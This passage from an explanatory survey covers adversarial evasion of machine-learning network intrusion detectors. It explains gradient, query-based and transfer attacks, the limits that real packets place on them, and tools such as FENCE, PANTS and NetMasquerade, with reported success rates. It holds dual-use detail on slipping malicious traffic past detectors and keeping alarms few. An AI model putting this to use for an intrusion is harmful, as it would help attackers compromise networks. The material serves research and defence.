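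A neural network is not one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. Their method made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered digits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this explanation, reporting that an image and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network bends more along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones. The attack works on many networks even if the linear explanation is wrong, but these findings suggest that a gradient calculated at the starting point may be inaccurate by the end of a long step.

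Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many short steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, first define a set of allowed changes, for instance every change of at most 0.8 per feature. After each step the attacker projects the result, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed point if it has left the set:

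x(next) = Project[ x(now) − a · sign(gradient of f at x(now)) ]

With a step size a of 0.3, the packet rate in the invented example goes from 1.5 to 1.2, then 0.9, then 0.6. The last value is 0.9 below the original, which exceeds the limit of 0.8, so the projection moves it back to 0.7. The weighted sum goes from 2.3 to 1.4, 0.5 and finally −0.1. The single large step ended at the same point because the detector's gradient is the same everywhere. In a network with a curved boundary, the gradient's direction can change at every step, so the two methods can end at different points.

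Such a search can also get stuck at a point where no small step helps although a better solution exists elsewhere, so attackers restart it from random points in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 restarts on each of several images, and the searches ended at many different points that were almost equally damaging. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than projected gradient descent, which has become a common test of a model's resistance. Their evidence came from images, where any pixel can take any value in its range. The set of allowed changes is much harder to specify for network traffic.

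### Searching without the weights

Gradient methods require access to the model itself, which an outsider rarely has. The alternatives differ in the feedback they need, and how the operator installed the detector largely determines which ones an attacker can use.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | When a deployed detector provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The architecture and weights | When the attacker has a copy of the model |
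| Score-based | A numerical score for each input | When the attacker can read its logs or alert screen, or it reports scores to users |
| Decision-based | The verdict on each input | When it is in-line and replies reveal which traffic got through |
| Transfer | A surrogate model and similar training traffic | No feedback from the detector needed |

A score-based attacker estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and observing how the score changes. Lowering the malicious flow's packet rate by 0.1 reduces the invented detector's score from 0.909 to 0.898, while raising the mean packet size by 0.1 reduces it only to 0.902. The first drop is one and a half times the second, which matches the ratio of the two features' weights. If the detector rounded its scores to two decimals, both changes would give 0.90, and the attacker would need larger steps to tell which feature mattered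 more.

Testing features one by one is expensive. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) puts the cost of an early attack of this kind, ZOO, at two queries per feature per step, over hundreds or thousands of steps. For 115 features that is 230 queries a step. Later attacks change all the features at once in a random direction u. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives the usual estimate, where μ is a small number:

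g = [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u

Two readings of f give a rough estimate of the gradient, which the attacker uses in a projected step as if it were exact. Some attacks skip the estimate and keep any random change that lowers f. Score-based attacks are generally stronger than attacks that use only the model's final decision, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). But Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) observe in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that deployed systems rarely reveal their scores.

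### Walking along the boundary

An attacker who sees only the detector's verdicts learns nothing from small changes to a blocked flow. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues therefore starts with an input that the detector already accepts. It makes random moves that bring this input closer to the blocked flow and keeps those that the detector still accepts. The input ends up close to the blocked flow but just on the accepted side of the boundary.

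The invented detector accepts the average flow, (0, 0, 0). An attacker can look for the boundary on the straight line from there to the malicious flow by repeatedly halving the interval. The detector blocks the flow halfway along, then blocks the one at a quarter, passes the one at an eighth and blocks the one at three sixteenths. After these four queries the attacker knows the boundary lies between an eighth and three sixteenths of the way along. The exact crossing point is a straight-line distance of 1.39 from the malicious flow. The nearest point on the whole boundary is 1.31 away, so searching along the boundary for a closer point would gain little in this case. In a network with thousands of inputs, the first crossing point is usually much further from the nearest one.

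*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) replaced most of the random walk with an estimate of the gradient's direction. At a point on the boundary, even a tiny change can flip the verdict. The attacker tries many small random changes there, multiplies each by +1 if the altered input passes and −1 if it doesn't, and averages the results. The average points roughly towards the accepted side. The attacker takes a step in that direction, returns to the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between the new point and the original input, and starts again. Chen and colleagues proved that the estimated direction approaches the true one as the random changes get smaller.

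These attacks need many queries, and against a security system the queries that get flagged are far riskier for the attacker than the rest. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) counted the flagged queries, meaning those that fell in the class the attack was trying to escape. On a standard image classifier, the Boundary Attack needed a median of 4,555 queries to get within a set distance of the original image, and 3,843 of them were flagged. HopSkipJump needed 1,752, of which 953 were flagged. An intrusion detector has far fewer input features than an image classifier, so evading it would probably take fewer queries. Even so, 953 extra alarms would be conspicuous on a network that normally has 145 a day, and the operator might block the sender long before the search finished.

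An attacker can set off fewer alarms by moving in small steps from the accepted flow. In the invented example, halving the interval set off three alarms in four queries. Moving one sixteenth of the way at a time, the attacker would pass twice and then be blocked at three sixteenths, learning the same information with only one alarm. Small steps take longer, however, when the boundary is far away. Debenedetti and colleagues built this idea into existing attacks and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but their stealthiest version for straight-line distance needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that unflagged queries also use up the attacker's resources, since such attacks can make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. For intrusion detection, *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred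 flagged queries are enough to alert the defenders.

Query attacks also rely on the same input always getting the same answer. A detector like Kitsune keeps running totals of recent traffic, so the attacker's earlier queries affect the features of the next one. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because packets get lost and servers stay silent for other reasons. An attacker could repeat each query to average out such errors, but this would generate more traffic.

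### Borrowing another model's weakness

A transfer attack does not need to query the target during the search. The attacker trains a surrogate model on similar traffic, uses a gradient method to find input changes that flip the surrogate's decision, and then tries those changes on the target. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar patterns. Transfer is the only one of the black-box methods that suits a passive monitor, which gives the attacker no feedback.

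The attacker still needs to know, or guess, which features the target uses. When two detectors use the same features, examples that fool one often fool the other, but not reliably. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, used eight attacks to generate examples against a feed-forward network, then tested them on other detection models, fifteen models in all. On average, 41% of the altered malicious samples passed as normal. An ensemble trained on adversarial examples let only 3% through.

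Studies disagree about how closely the surrogate has to resemble the target. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested surrogates against language models that classify traffic. Examples made with logistic regression, the same type of model as the invented detector, succeeded about half the time, as often as those made with XGBoost, a much more complex model built from decision trees. Both surrogates were very different from the targets. In *NetGuise* (2026), which concerns disguising traffic from censors' classifiers, the choice of surrogate mattered more. Changes optimised on the smaller of two neural surrogates transferred poorly to more expressive targets, particularly transformer-based ones, while the larger surrogate gave stronger and steadier results. Even when the target shared the surrogate's architecture and differed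 only in its training run, success fell by 5.8–14.4%.

A simpler surrogate may work better for attacking autoencoders. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) describes an attack whose surrogate is an autoencoder without the non-linear functions between its layers. Removing these functions improved transfer to other autoencoder-based detectors, possibly because the search could no longer exploit peculiarities of one network's curved decision boundary.

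### Early attacks on intrusion detectors

The first studies of neural intrusion detectors applied these methods directly to feature vectors. Clements and colleagues attacked Kitsune with full knowledge of the model. They rebuilt its autoencoders in another software framework, left out the part that computes features from packets, and altered the features themselves, using recorded traffic from the Mirai botnet. Their best method, the elastic-net attack, penalizes the total amount of change, which tends to concentrate the change in a few features. They report that changing 1.38 features on average was enough to fool the detector. The paper's detailed results give 1.21 features for this attack, and 1.01 after tuning, with a success rate of 100%.

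These numbers probably don't measure evasion. Clements and colleagues define an integrity violation as malicious traffic that escapes detection, but the runs they report under that name start from 1,000 benign samples, and flipping the verdict on a benign sample produces a false alarm. The size of the changes also fits false alarms better than evasion. The altered features moved by about 4.5 times the range seen in training, and pushing a feature that far out of its normal range is much more likely to raise an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which triggers an alarm, than to lower it.

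The other set of runs, which apparently started from malicious samples, better shows how hard evasion was. The elastic-net attack still always succeeded but had to change 8.74 features. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 4% of the time, and a method that alters the most influential features one by one never succeeded. Clements and colleagues chose the samples with scores closest to the threshold, so typical malicious traffic would probably have needed larger changes.

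In *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022) tested attackers with less knowledge. NIDSGAN trains one neural network, the generator, to change malicious flows so that they pass as benign. A second network is trained to distinguish the altered flows from real attack flows, which trains the generator to keep its flows realistic. The method also leaves unchanged the features that define the attack or the protocol, and keeps every other feature within the range seen for that type of attack.

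Against three neural detectors, the average success rate was 99% when the attacker had the detector's training data, 85% when the attacker had up to 10,000 other flows labelled by the detector, and 70% with 740 or fewer. The rate is the share of altered flows whose label changed from malicious to benign. The averages conceal a wide gap between the two collections of traffic that Zolbayar and colleagues used, shown here as the range across the three detectors:

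| Flows labelled by the target | NSL-KDD | CICIDS-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 19–27% | 90–96% |
| 740 | 51–60% | 98–99% |
| 10,000 | 85–96% | 99% |

On NSL-KDD, an attacker with few labelled flows did better by sending altered flows to the target and retraining the surrogate on the target's verdicts. With 740 initial flows, this raised success to between 64% and 70%. The attacker could need up to three times as many flows in total, about 2,200, and would have to learn the detector's verdict on each. Zolbayar and colleagues suggest spreading the flows over weeks or months to avoid notice, but acknowledge that the detector might change in the meantime.

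In a comparison of NIDSGAN with two older attacks, all three succeeded every time when every feature could vary freely. When changes to the features were limited, and with about 60,000 flows for training, NIDSGAN succeeded 96% of the time and the older attacks 19% and 0%. Success rates from studies without such limits are therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

Neither study sent altered traffic past a working detector. Clements and colleagues left the problem of turning altered features back into packets to future work, and Zolbayar and colleagues named tools that could replay edited traffic but put off the experiments. Even if each feature stays within its usual range, there may be no sequence of packets that produces the whole combination. This problem is especially severe for Kitsune. Changing one packet alters dozens of its features at once, so a vector that differs from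 a real one in a single feature may not correspond to any possible traffic.

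## Turning a feature change into packets that still work

An attacker who has found a feature vector that evades the detector still has to find packets that produce those features and also carry out the intrusion. In *Analysis of Neural Network Detectors for Network Attacks*, a later version of their paper on the ARP detector, Zou, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 general-purpose attack methods, including the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and HopSkipJump. Nine of the methods produced a total of 588 altered samples that the detector classified as benign. When Zou and colleagues sent the corresponding packets to a target machine, the ARP poisoning failed every time.

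### Vectors that no traffic produces

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains real objects such as packets or programs, from the feature space, which contains the vectors a model takes as input. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). The detector only computes φ, but an attacker who starts from a vector that evades detection has to find an object that φ maps to it, and φ usually has no inverse.

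One reason is that different traffic can give the same vector. Two packets of 100 and 300 bytes have the same mean size as two packets of 200 bytes each. This need not be a problem for an attacker, who can pick whichever version is more convenient. A more serious problem is that many vectors match no traffic at all, because features calculated from the same packets depend on each other. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) gives the example of a detector that uses the shortest and the longest gap between packets. A gradient method treats these as separate numbers, so it may make the "shortest" gap longer than the "longest".

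Some features are exact functions of other features. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2019), in *Towards Evaluation of NIDSs in Adversarial Setting*, point out that the average gap between packets equals the flow's duration divided by one less than the number of packets. A flow of 11 packets that lasts 5 seconds has an average gap of 0.5 seconds, and an attacker can change that average only by changing the duration or the number of packets.

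Unconstrained attacks break such equations in practice. In *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on a neural network that uses web-proxy logs to identify malicious internet domains. The attack succeeded on 98% of samples at the largest distance they allowed. In the paper's example, only one machine contacted the domain, so the total number of connections should equal the average per machine, but the altered vector has a total of 233.56 and an average of 59.94.

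If φ has no inverse but is differentiable, an attacker can backpropagate the gradient through it to the object, as attacks on image classifiers do with pixels. This is difficult for network traffic because packets come in whole numbers and feature-extraction code often has steps without a useful gradient. The attacker then has to search for traffic whose features are close to the desired vector.

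### What an attack on real traffic must respect

Pierazzi and colleagues worked mainly on Android malware, but they propose four constraints that apply to any attack on real objects. One is the set of available transformations, meaning the edits the attacker can make. For traffic, Hashemi and colleagues list three: splitting one packet into several, changing the delay between packets, and injecting extra packets. Jin and Apostolaki also allow padding, which adds meaningless bytes to a packet. A sender can't answer a message before it arrives, acknowledge a packet the other side hasn't sent, or pad a packet beyond the network's maximum size, typically 1,500 bytes. The attacker also has no direct control over the victim's packets, although many detectors compute features from them.

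The edited traffic must also keep its semantics, meaning that it must still do what the attacker sent it to do. A port scan, for example, must still find out which ports are open. Jin and Apostolaki mention an internet phone call whose packets are delayed until it resembles web browsing, which may fool the classifier but makes conversation impossible. It is difficult to test whether an altered attack still works. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that a flood of traffic affects a government network and a small business very differently, and that it is hard to say whether a reconnaissance attack gathered anything useful. Researchers therefore often use a substitute test, such as whether the total delay stays under a limit.

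Plausibility means the result looks ordinary to a person who inspects it. For traffic, that person is most likely an analyst reading connection logs.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing, which means the attacker's changes must survive any step other than machine learning that might undo them. Hashemi and colleagues inject decoy packets that the detector counts but the target either ignores or never receives. This exploits the kind of mismatch that Ptacek and Newsham described in 1998. A traffic normaliser, a device that rewrites or drops ambiguous incoming packets, can remove this mismatch. The team left normalisers out of their tests, arguing that few networks use them because they add delay, interfere with diagnostic tools and can cause packets to circulate endlessly. They add that an attacker facing a normaliser could still delay and split packets.

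Meeting these constraints usually changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the result of a sequence of edits T as

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here x is the original vector, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effect. η has been compared to the projection step in projected gradient descent, which moves a point back into the allowed set. In projected gradient descent the attacker can calculate where the point will land, but with real objects the attacker often has to make the edit and then compute the features to find out. The side effect doesn't follow the gradient, so it can raise or lower the score.

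### The invented detector under these limits

With its weights of 1.2, −0.8 and −1.0, the invented detector gives a lower score to a flow with a lower packet rate, larger packets and a larger share of bytes from the server. The available edits do the following:

| Edit by the sender | Packet rate | Mean packet size | Server's share of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay packets | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
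| Pad packets | Unchanged | Rises | Falls |
| Split packets | Rises | Falls | Roughly unchanged |
| Inject decoys | Rises | Depends on the decoys | Falls |

Splitting packets would make this flow look worse. None of the edits raises the server's share, which depends on what the server sends back. An attacker might get the server to send more, for instance by requesting a large file over the same connection, but not every attack allows this.

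In the earlier calculation, moving all three features by 0.8 got the flow past the detector. Suppose the attacker slows and pads real packets by the same amount, and each unit of padding lowers the server's share by 0.2 units. The share then falls from −0.6 to −0.76 instead of rising to 0.2. The weighted sum is 0.86 and the score is 0.70, so the detector flags the flow.

To succeed, the attacker has to change the other two features more. If the server's share stayed fixed, each would have to move by 2.3 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 1.15, compared with 0.77 when all three were free. But padding also lowers the share, so each unit of padding reduces the weighted sum by 0.6 instead of 0.8, and each feature has to move by 2.3 / (1.2 + 0.8 − 0.2), or about 1.28.

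This makes the attack slower. Suppose flows in the training traffic average 60 packets per second with a standard deviation of 40, so the malicious flow runs at 120, and suppose the attack needs 12,000 packets:

| What the attacker can change | Change in each feature | Packets per second | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 120 | 100 s |
| All three features freely | 0.77 | 89 | 134 s |
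| Rate and size, with the share fixed | 1.15 | 74 | 162 s |
| Rate and size, with padding lowering the share | 1.28 | 69 | 174 s |
| Rate only | 1.92 | 43 | 277 s |

An extra 74 seconds hardly matters in a port scan, but it matters a lot in a flood, which depends on a high packet rate. At 69 packets per second, the attacker would need a second flow to maintain the original rate.

Padding can replace some of the delay. If the attack could take at most 20% longer, the rate could fall only to 100 packets per second, which lowers the weighted sum by 0.6. Padding would have to lower it by the other 1.7. Each standard deviation of added packet size lowers the sum by 0.6, so the mean size would have to rise by 2.83 standard deviations. At 300 bytes per standard deviation, it would go from 350 to 1,200 bytes. That is within the usual maximum packet size, but the attacker would send more than three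 times as much data.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some feature vector within the known limits flips the decision. They also prove that such a vector guarantees that an attack exists if the attacker knows edits that can change every feature by any permitted amount. No edit sets the server's share in the invented detector, so its attacker doesn't meet this second condition but still succeeds. A defender therefore can't infer that a detector is safe because the attacker can't control some of its features.

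Side effects also make it risky to aim for a vector that only just passes. Pierazzi and colleagues show that if the attacker starts from the vector the model accepts most confidently, side effects can only reduce that confidence or leave it unchanged, but some of the margin may survive. A vector near the threshold has little margin to lose, so whether the real traffic passes depends partly on luck.

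### Keeping the vector consistent during the search

Attackers can build some of these limits into the search itself. Sheatsley and colleagues expected the limits to make intrusion detectors harder to fool than image classifiers. To test this, they had a program learn logical rules from the training data. The rules restrict the values the other features can take given the protocol. For instance, a TCP flow must have a port number between 1 and 65,535. The rules allow a feature with a protocol if the two occur together in at least one training example. On the NSL-KDD data, they allow 112 features for TCP flows, but only 27 for UDP flows and 29 for ICMP flows, which carry control messages such as pings.

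The attack changes the most influential feature and then applies the rules. For example, the file-transfer service TFTP runs over UDP, and FTP runs over TCP. If the attack changes the service from TFTP to FTP, it also changes the protocol to TCP and sets to zero every feature that TCP flows don't have.

The rules made almost no difference to the attack, which succeeded more than 95% of the time on two collections of network traffic, about as often as on images. On NSL-KDD it changed about four features per sample in a typical run. Sheatsley and colleagues also tested an attacker who controlled only some of the 41 original features, chosen at random. Success began to decline at around 12 features and was still nearly 50% with five. They concluded that network constraints do not appear to make detectors more robust.

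This conclusion holds for the rules they tested, which are loose. Each rule gives a feature its own range for a given protocol, so the rules can't require an average to equal a total divided by a count. They also can't check whether the attack still works. The most common changes were to set the service to IRC, a chat system, and to raise the number of operations on access-control files, because those values occurred mostly in benign samples. But an attacker who switches to IRC traffic can no longer attack a mail server.

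The detector was also weak. In one run, it classified 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious samples (39%) as benign before anyone altered them. Sheatsley and colleagues themselves say that building matching traffic by hand is intractable, though they suggest commercial traffic generators could help.

Learned rules can be too loose and admit impossible traffic, or too strict and exclude real attacks, since a legal combination may be missing from the training data. *CaFA* (2025), which attacks models that use tabular data, evaluates its rules by soundness and completeness and reports better results than earlier work. It counts an attempt as successful only if the altered sample fools the model and satisfies the rules.

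Chernikova and Oprea's method, FENCE, deals directly with the numerical relationships between features. It sorts dependent features into families, such as the total, minimum and maximum number of bytes per connection on one port. At each step it finds the feature with the largest gradient. If that feature belongs to a family, FENCE changes one representative feature and recalculates the rest of the family from it. If the resulting sample is too far from the original, FENCE halves the change until the sample is within the distance limit.

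On the malicious-domain classifier, this succeeded on 98.3% of 412 samples at the largest distance. Chernikova and Oprea also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack first and repaired the dependent features afterwards, which worked on only 2 of the 412. This difference helps explain why constraints seem to protect detectors in some experiments and not in others. Constraints defeat attacks that don't account for them, like the two older attacks in Zolbayar and colleagues' comparison, but an attack that satisfies them from the start may lose very little effectiveness.

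The other experiment used recorded traffic from a botnet called Neris. The detector summarises each machine's connections over one minute in 756 features, grouped by port. The attacker can influence 432 of them. FENCE leaves the malicious connections alone and adds new ones, so the original attack should work as before. FENCE evaded the detector 99% of the time at a distance of 16. In one example, the attacker adds 12 connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, each with 87 packets of 1,292 bytes, which adds only about 1.35 megabytes of traffic in total.

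It is less certain that those connections would look plausible. Each lasts 432 seconds and gets no reply, whereas a TCP sender normally waits for a reply before sending data. An analyst reading the log might notice 12 of these in a row, and a firewall that tracks connections might block them. However, the botnet recording already contained at least one unanswered connection of this kind.

A feature vector can satisfy every equation and still be impractical to produce. In one of FENCE's altered samples, the age of a domain's registration rises from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge the difficulty and note that an attacker who can't make this change could set the program to leave that feature unchanged.

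### Asking a solver for the packets

FENCE needs an update rule for each family of features. PANTS, a system by Jin and Apostolaki, instead uses an SMT solver for the backward step. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or proves that there are none. In PANTS, a gradient method first proposes a feature vector that fools the classifier. The system then translates those features, the attacker's abilities and the rules of the network into conditions on individual packets.

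They illustrate this with a flow of three packets, in which the attacker sends the first and third and the other side sends the second. The attacker can delay or pad only those two packets, and the total delay can't exceed 20% of the flow's duration. To use invented numbers, suppose the gaps before the packets are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, so the attacker can add at most 0.2 seconds. The gradient method proposes an average gap of 0.4 seconds and a longest gap of 0.7. The solver can satisfy both by delaying each of the attacker's packets by 0.1 seconds, which gives gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. If the proposed longest gap were 0.9 seconds, the last packet would need a delay of 0.3 seconds, and the solver would find no valid flow.

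PANTS keeps searching at that point, because a flow may fool the classifier without matching every proposed feature. It starts with the feature that the gradient method changed most and adds the others one at a time, dropping any that leave the solver without a solution. It never drops the limits on packets. Each solution is a real sequence of packet sizes and times. PANTS recomputes the features from that sequence and checks whether the classifier still gets it wrong.

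Jin and Apostolaki tested PANTS on classifiers that detect VPN traffic, identify mobile apps and estimate video quality, but not on an intrusion detector. They simulated attackers along the route, who could only delay packets, and attackers at one end of the connection, who could also inject up to 20 packets. PANTS had a median success rate of 35.31%, compared with 19.57% for Amoeba, which learns by trial and error, and 10.31% for BAP, which trains a generator to alter each packet. These rates are percentages of all the original flows, and an attack counts as a success only if it fools the classifier and respects the limits.

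PANTS has one advantage in this comparison, because it has full access to the classifier and Amoeba doesn't. Results also varied widely around the median. In one set of tests with the attacker at the end of the connection, PANTS fooled a transformer 99.8% of the time and a simpler feed-forward network 81% of the time. Realistic limits therefore protected some classifiers much more than others.

### Editing packets and checking the score

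An attacker can avoid the backward step by editing packets, computing their features and keeping the edits that lower the score. Pierazzi and colleagues call this a problem-driven search, and newer attacks such as *NetGuise* also work directly on the traffic. The resulting feature vectors are always possible because they come from packets. But the attacker has to try many edits without a gradient to help choose them.

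Hashemi and colleagues modified packets to evade Kitsune, assuming the attacker has an exact copy of the detector. The attacker tests each packet on the copy before sending it. If the score is too high, the attacker tries waiting up to 15 seconds, then splitting the packet. Waiting makes earlier packets count for less in Kitsune's running totals. In the totals that halve every second, a five-second pause reduces their weight to about 3%. When the victim's own packet would trigger the alarm, the attacker's only option is to send a decoy beforehand to shift the totals.

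Hashemi and colleagues also attacked two detectors that score whole flows, DAGMM and one based on a BiGAN, but worked with feature vectors instead of packets. They kept features of the victim's packets fixed and recalculated those that follow from other features. Some features, such as the standard deviation of packet sizes, depend on the full sequence of packets and could not be recalculated this way. They let the search change such features when necessary and pushed the score well below the threshold to leave a margin for error. They concede that some of the resulting vectors may match no real traffic, so their figures for these two detectors are a lower bound on robustness.

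| Detector | What it scores | Detection rate, original attacks | Detection rate, altered attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, with a different final model | Packets | 43.6% | 16.6% |
| DAGMM | Flows | 60.8% | 35.2% |
| BiGAN-based | Flows | 49.3% | 35.7% |

These are averages over the attacks in the CICIDS-2017 recordings, and the drop for single attacks was as large as 70 percentage points. The detectors were already unusable before the attacks were altered, because Hashemi and colleagues set the thresholds so that each detector flagged 10% of normal traffic, a hundred times the false positive rate that Mirsky and colleagues chose for Kitsune. That is about 4 million false alarms in four days, out of nearly 40 million normal packets. Hashemi and colleagues also replaced Kitsune's autoencoders with another model that detected more of the attacks. A threshold that raised fewer false alarms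 would make evasion easier, but the detectors would also miss more of the unaltered attacks.

The edited packets came from recorded traffic, so the victim's replies stay the same whatever the attacker changes. Hashemi and colleagues argued from the protocols' rules that the attacks would still work, but did not launch them against a live target.

Zou and colleagues sent their packets to a live target and found that none of the 588 altered samples worked. Their detector reads 42 bytes, the length of an ARP message with its Ethernet header, so any vector of whole numbers between 0 and 255 can be written directly as a packet, and a missing inverse can't explain the failure. They examined the packets from the elastic-net attack and found that most had lost the code that identifies an ARP message. In the rest, the attack had changed other fields that must keep fixed values, so the recipient might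 discard those packets. Zou and colleagues call this an elementary mistake that no sensible attacker would make. The experiment is therefore evidence against using general-purpose methods unchanged, but it doesn't show much about how well the detector would resist a careful attacker.

Their own method masks the fixed bytes so that the search cannot change them, and rounds every other value to one its field allows. They count an attack as successful only if the packets compromise the target and the detector, working from traffic captured on the network, classifies them as benign.

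Zou and colleagues also applied the method to DNS cache poisoning, in which an attacker sends false answers to a DNS server so that it directs users to the wrong address. This is harder because the detector looks at six packets at a time. Some of those come from other machines, which the attacker can't control, and a value in one packet may have to match a value in another. The attacker therefore records a session and replays it to make the other machines' packets more predictable. They report that the method can produce packets that carry out the attack and evade the detector, for both ARP and DNS cache poisoning.

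## What packet-level evasion experiments found

Several research groups have built attacks that edit traffic and tested whether detectors accept the result. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Network Intrusion Detection in IoT Systems*, Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a surrogate copy of the detector Kitsune with a small amount of data and used it to find the parts of each packet that most affected the score. The attack succeeded 94.31% of the time on average and changed less than 0.005% of the bytes in the malicious packets. That percentage is a poor measure of how much the detector's input changed, because Kitsune computes its features from packet sizes and timing, not from content.

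*Deep PackGen* (Hore, Ghadermazi and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The program edited raw malicious packets, and classifiers labeled the edited packets benign 66.4% of the time on average.

Training a surrogate requires traffic, which an outsider may have to produce. In *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who gathers public information about a network of internet-connected devices, builds a similar network and trains a surrogate on its recorded traffic. Of the common flow features, this attacker directly controls only the duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. Changing these also changes totals and rates, but the attacker can't change how many packets and bytes come back. Debicha and colleagues report that the attack evaded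 conventional machine-learning detectors, which need less computing power than neural networks.

### Learning from dropped traffic

NetMasquerade, an attack by Liu and colleagues, does not use a surrogate of the detector. It learns about the detector only from whether traffic gets through, and about normal traffic from public recordings. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network called Traffic-BERT on more than a million flows from an internet backbone link. They hid the sizes and delays of some packets in each flow and trained the network to fill them in. Traffic-BERT can therefore predict a size and delay that would look ordinary at a given point in a flow.

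At each step, a second, much smaller network chooses either a packet to retime or a place to insert a decoy packet, so a flow of 10 packets offers 21 choices (10 packets and 11 places). Traffic-BERT supplies the new values, and the attacker sends the altered flow to see whether the detector blocks it. The original packets keep their sizes and contents.

The reward for each step is the increase in the share of original packets that get through, minus a small penalty for each change. For floods, the reward also includes a term for the sending rate, because a slow flood does little harm. If a flow has 20 original packets and the penalty is 0.05, a decoy that gets 8 more of them through receives a reward of 8/20 − 0.05 = 0.35, and one that gets no more through receives −0.05. The penalty trains the network to make few changes, and Liu and colleagues capped them at ten per flow.

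The experiments tested twelve kinds of malicious traffic, including scans, floods, botnet traffic and encrypted web attacks, against six detectors, for 72 combinations. The paper's total of 80 scenarios apparently also includes eight tests against a certified defence. The success rate is the share of malicious flows that the detector misses when its threshold is set to maximise the F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision.

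| Detector | Type of model | NetMasquerade, average | NetMasquerade, worst case | Random changes, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | Mostly clustering | 98.8% | 93.6% | 52.2% |
| FlowLens | Random forest | 97.2% | 91.0% | 52.9% |
| NetBeacon | Boosted decision trees | 98.1% | 84.5% | 39.2% |
| Detector using packet sizes and delays | Recurrent neural network | 97.8% | 84.9% | 44.9% |
| Detector using CICFlowMeter features | Feed-forward neural network | 96.3% | 74.8% | 50.3% |
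| Kitsune | Autoencoders | 91.8% | 75.2% | 41.6% |

The average success rate over all six detectors is 96.65%. The paper's abstract gives this as "over 96.65%", which could be mistaken for a minimum, but the rate for individual attacks was as low as 74.75%. The paper's text gives 99.1% for Kitsune, but its detailed results for Kitsune average 91.8%, and only that figure is consistent with the overall average.

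The last column shows a much cruder attack, which changes delays at random and injects random or duplicated packets. It succeeded 39–53% of the time with the same number of changes as NetMasquerade, so these detectors were easy to evade even without a trained attacker.

Liu and colleagues also replaced parts of NetMasquerade to see what each contributed. In tests on two detectors, the full attack succeeded about 98% of the time on average. Choosing the positions at random reduced this to 43%. Keeping the learned positions but filling them with the flow's average values reduced it to 72%. Choosing the right positions therefore mattered more than filling them with realistic values.

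Training Traffic-BERT took about 75 hours on a machine with one high-end graphics processor, but an attacker can do this in advance and reuse the model. NetMasquerade then typically took an hour to learn to evade a particular detector, after which it produced about 4,200 altered packets per second.

### What NetMasquerade requires of the detector

NetMasquerade can learn only if the detector is in-line and drops or slows the traffic it flags. Liu and colleagues argue that open-source in-line detectors do this by default. A detector that blocked the sender's address after the first few alarms would interrupt the learning, although an attacker with a botnet could continue from other addresses.

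The attack also relies on the detector ignoring payloads. This lets the attacker probe with harmless packets that have the same sizes and delays as the real attack. A detector that reads packet bytes, such as the ARP detector of Zou and colleagues, could classify a harmless probe differently from the attack it imitates. Organisations also tend to use learned detectors alongside signature-based ones, which could still recognise an unencrypted payload.

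NetMasquerade needs a machine behind the detector to answer its probes. A missing reply does not prove that the detector blocked the probe, so Liu and colleagues tested the attack with some of the feedback made deliberately unreliable. With 5% noise, the success rate fell by about 6 percentage points on average. With 30% noise, it fell further but did not collapse.

The number of probes required may be the greatest practical obstacle for an attacker. NetMasquerade reached 36% of its final success rate against NetBeacon after 200 probes, 70% after 500 and 89% after 1,000. It usually needed 1,000 to 2,000 probes to finish learning. Liu and colleagues consider this number inconspicuous because one data-centre server handles about 500 flows per second, and they say it is below the level at which common products report a scan.

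But operators look at alarms as well as total traffic. The detector blocks many of NetMasquerade's early probes and can log each one. As with other query attacks, a few hundred extra alarms within an hour could expose the attacker. After training, NetMasquerade no longer needs feedback, because it estimates the value of each change itself and stops when the estimate is high enough.

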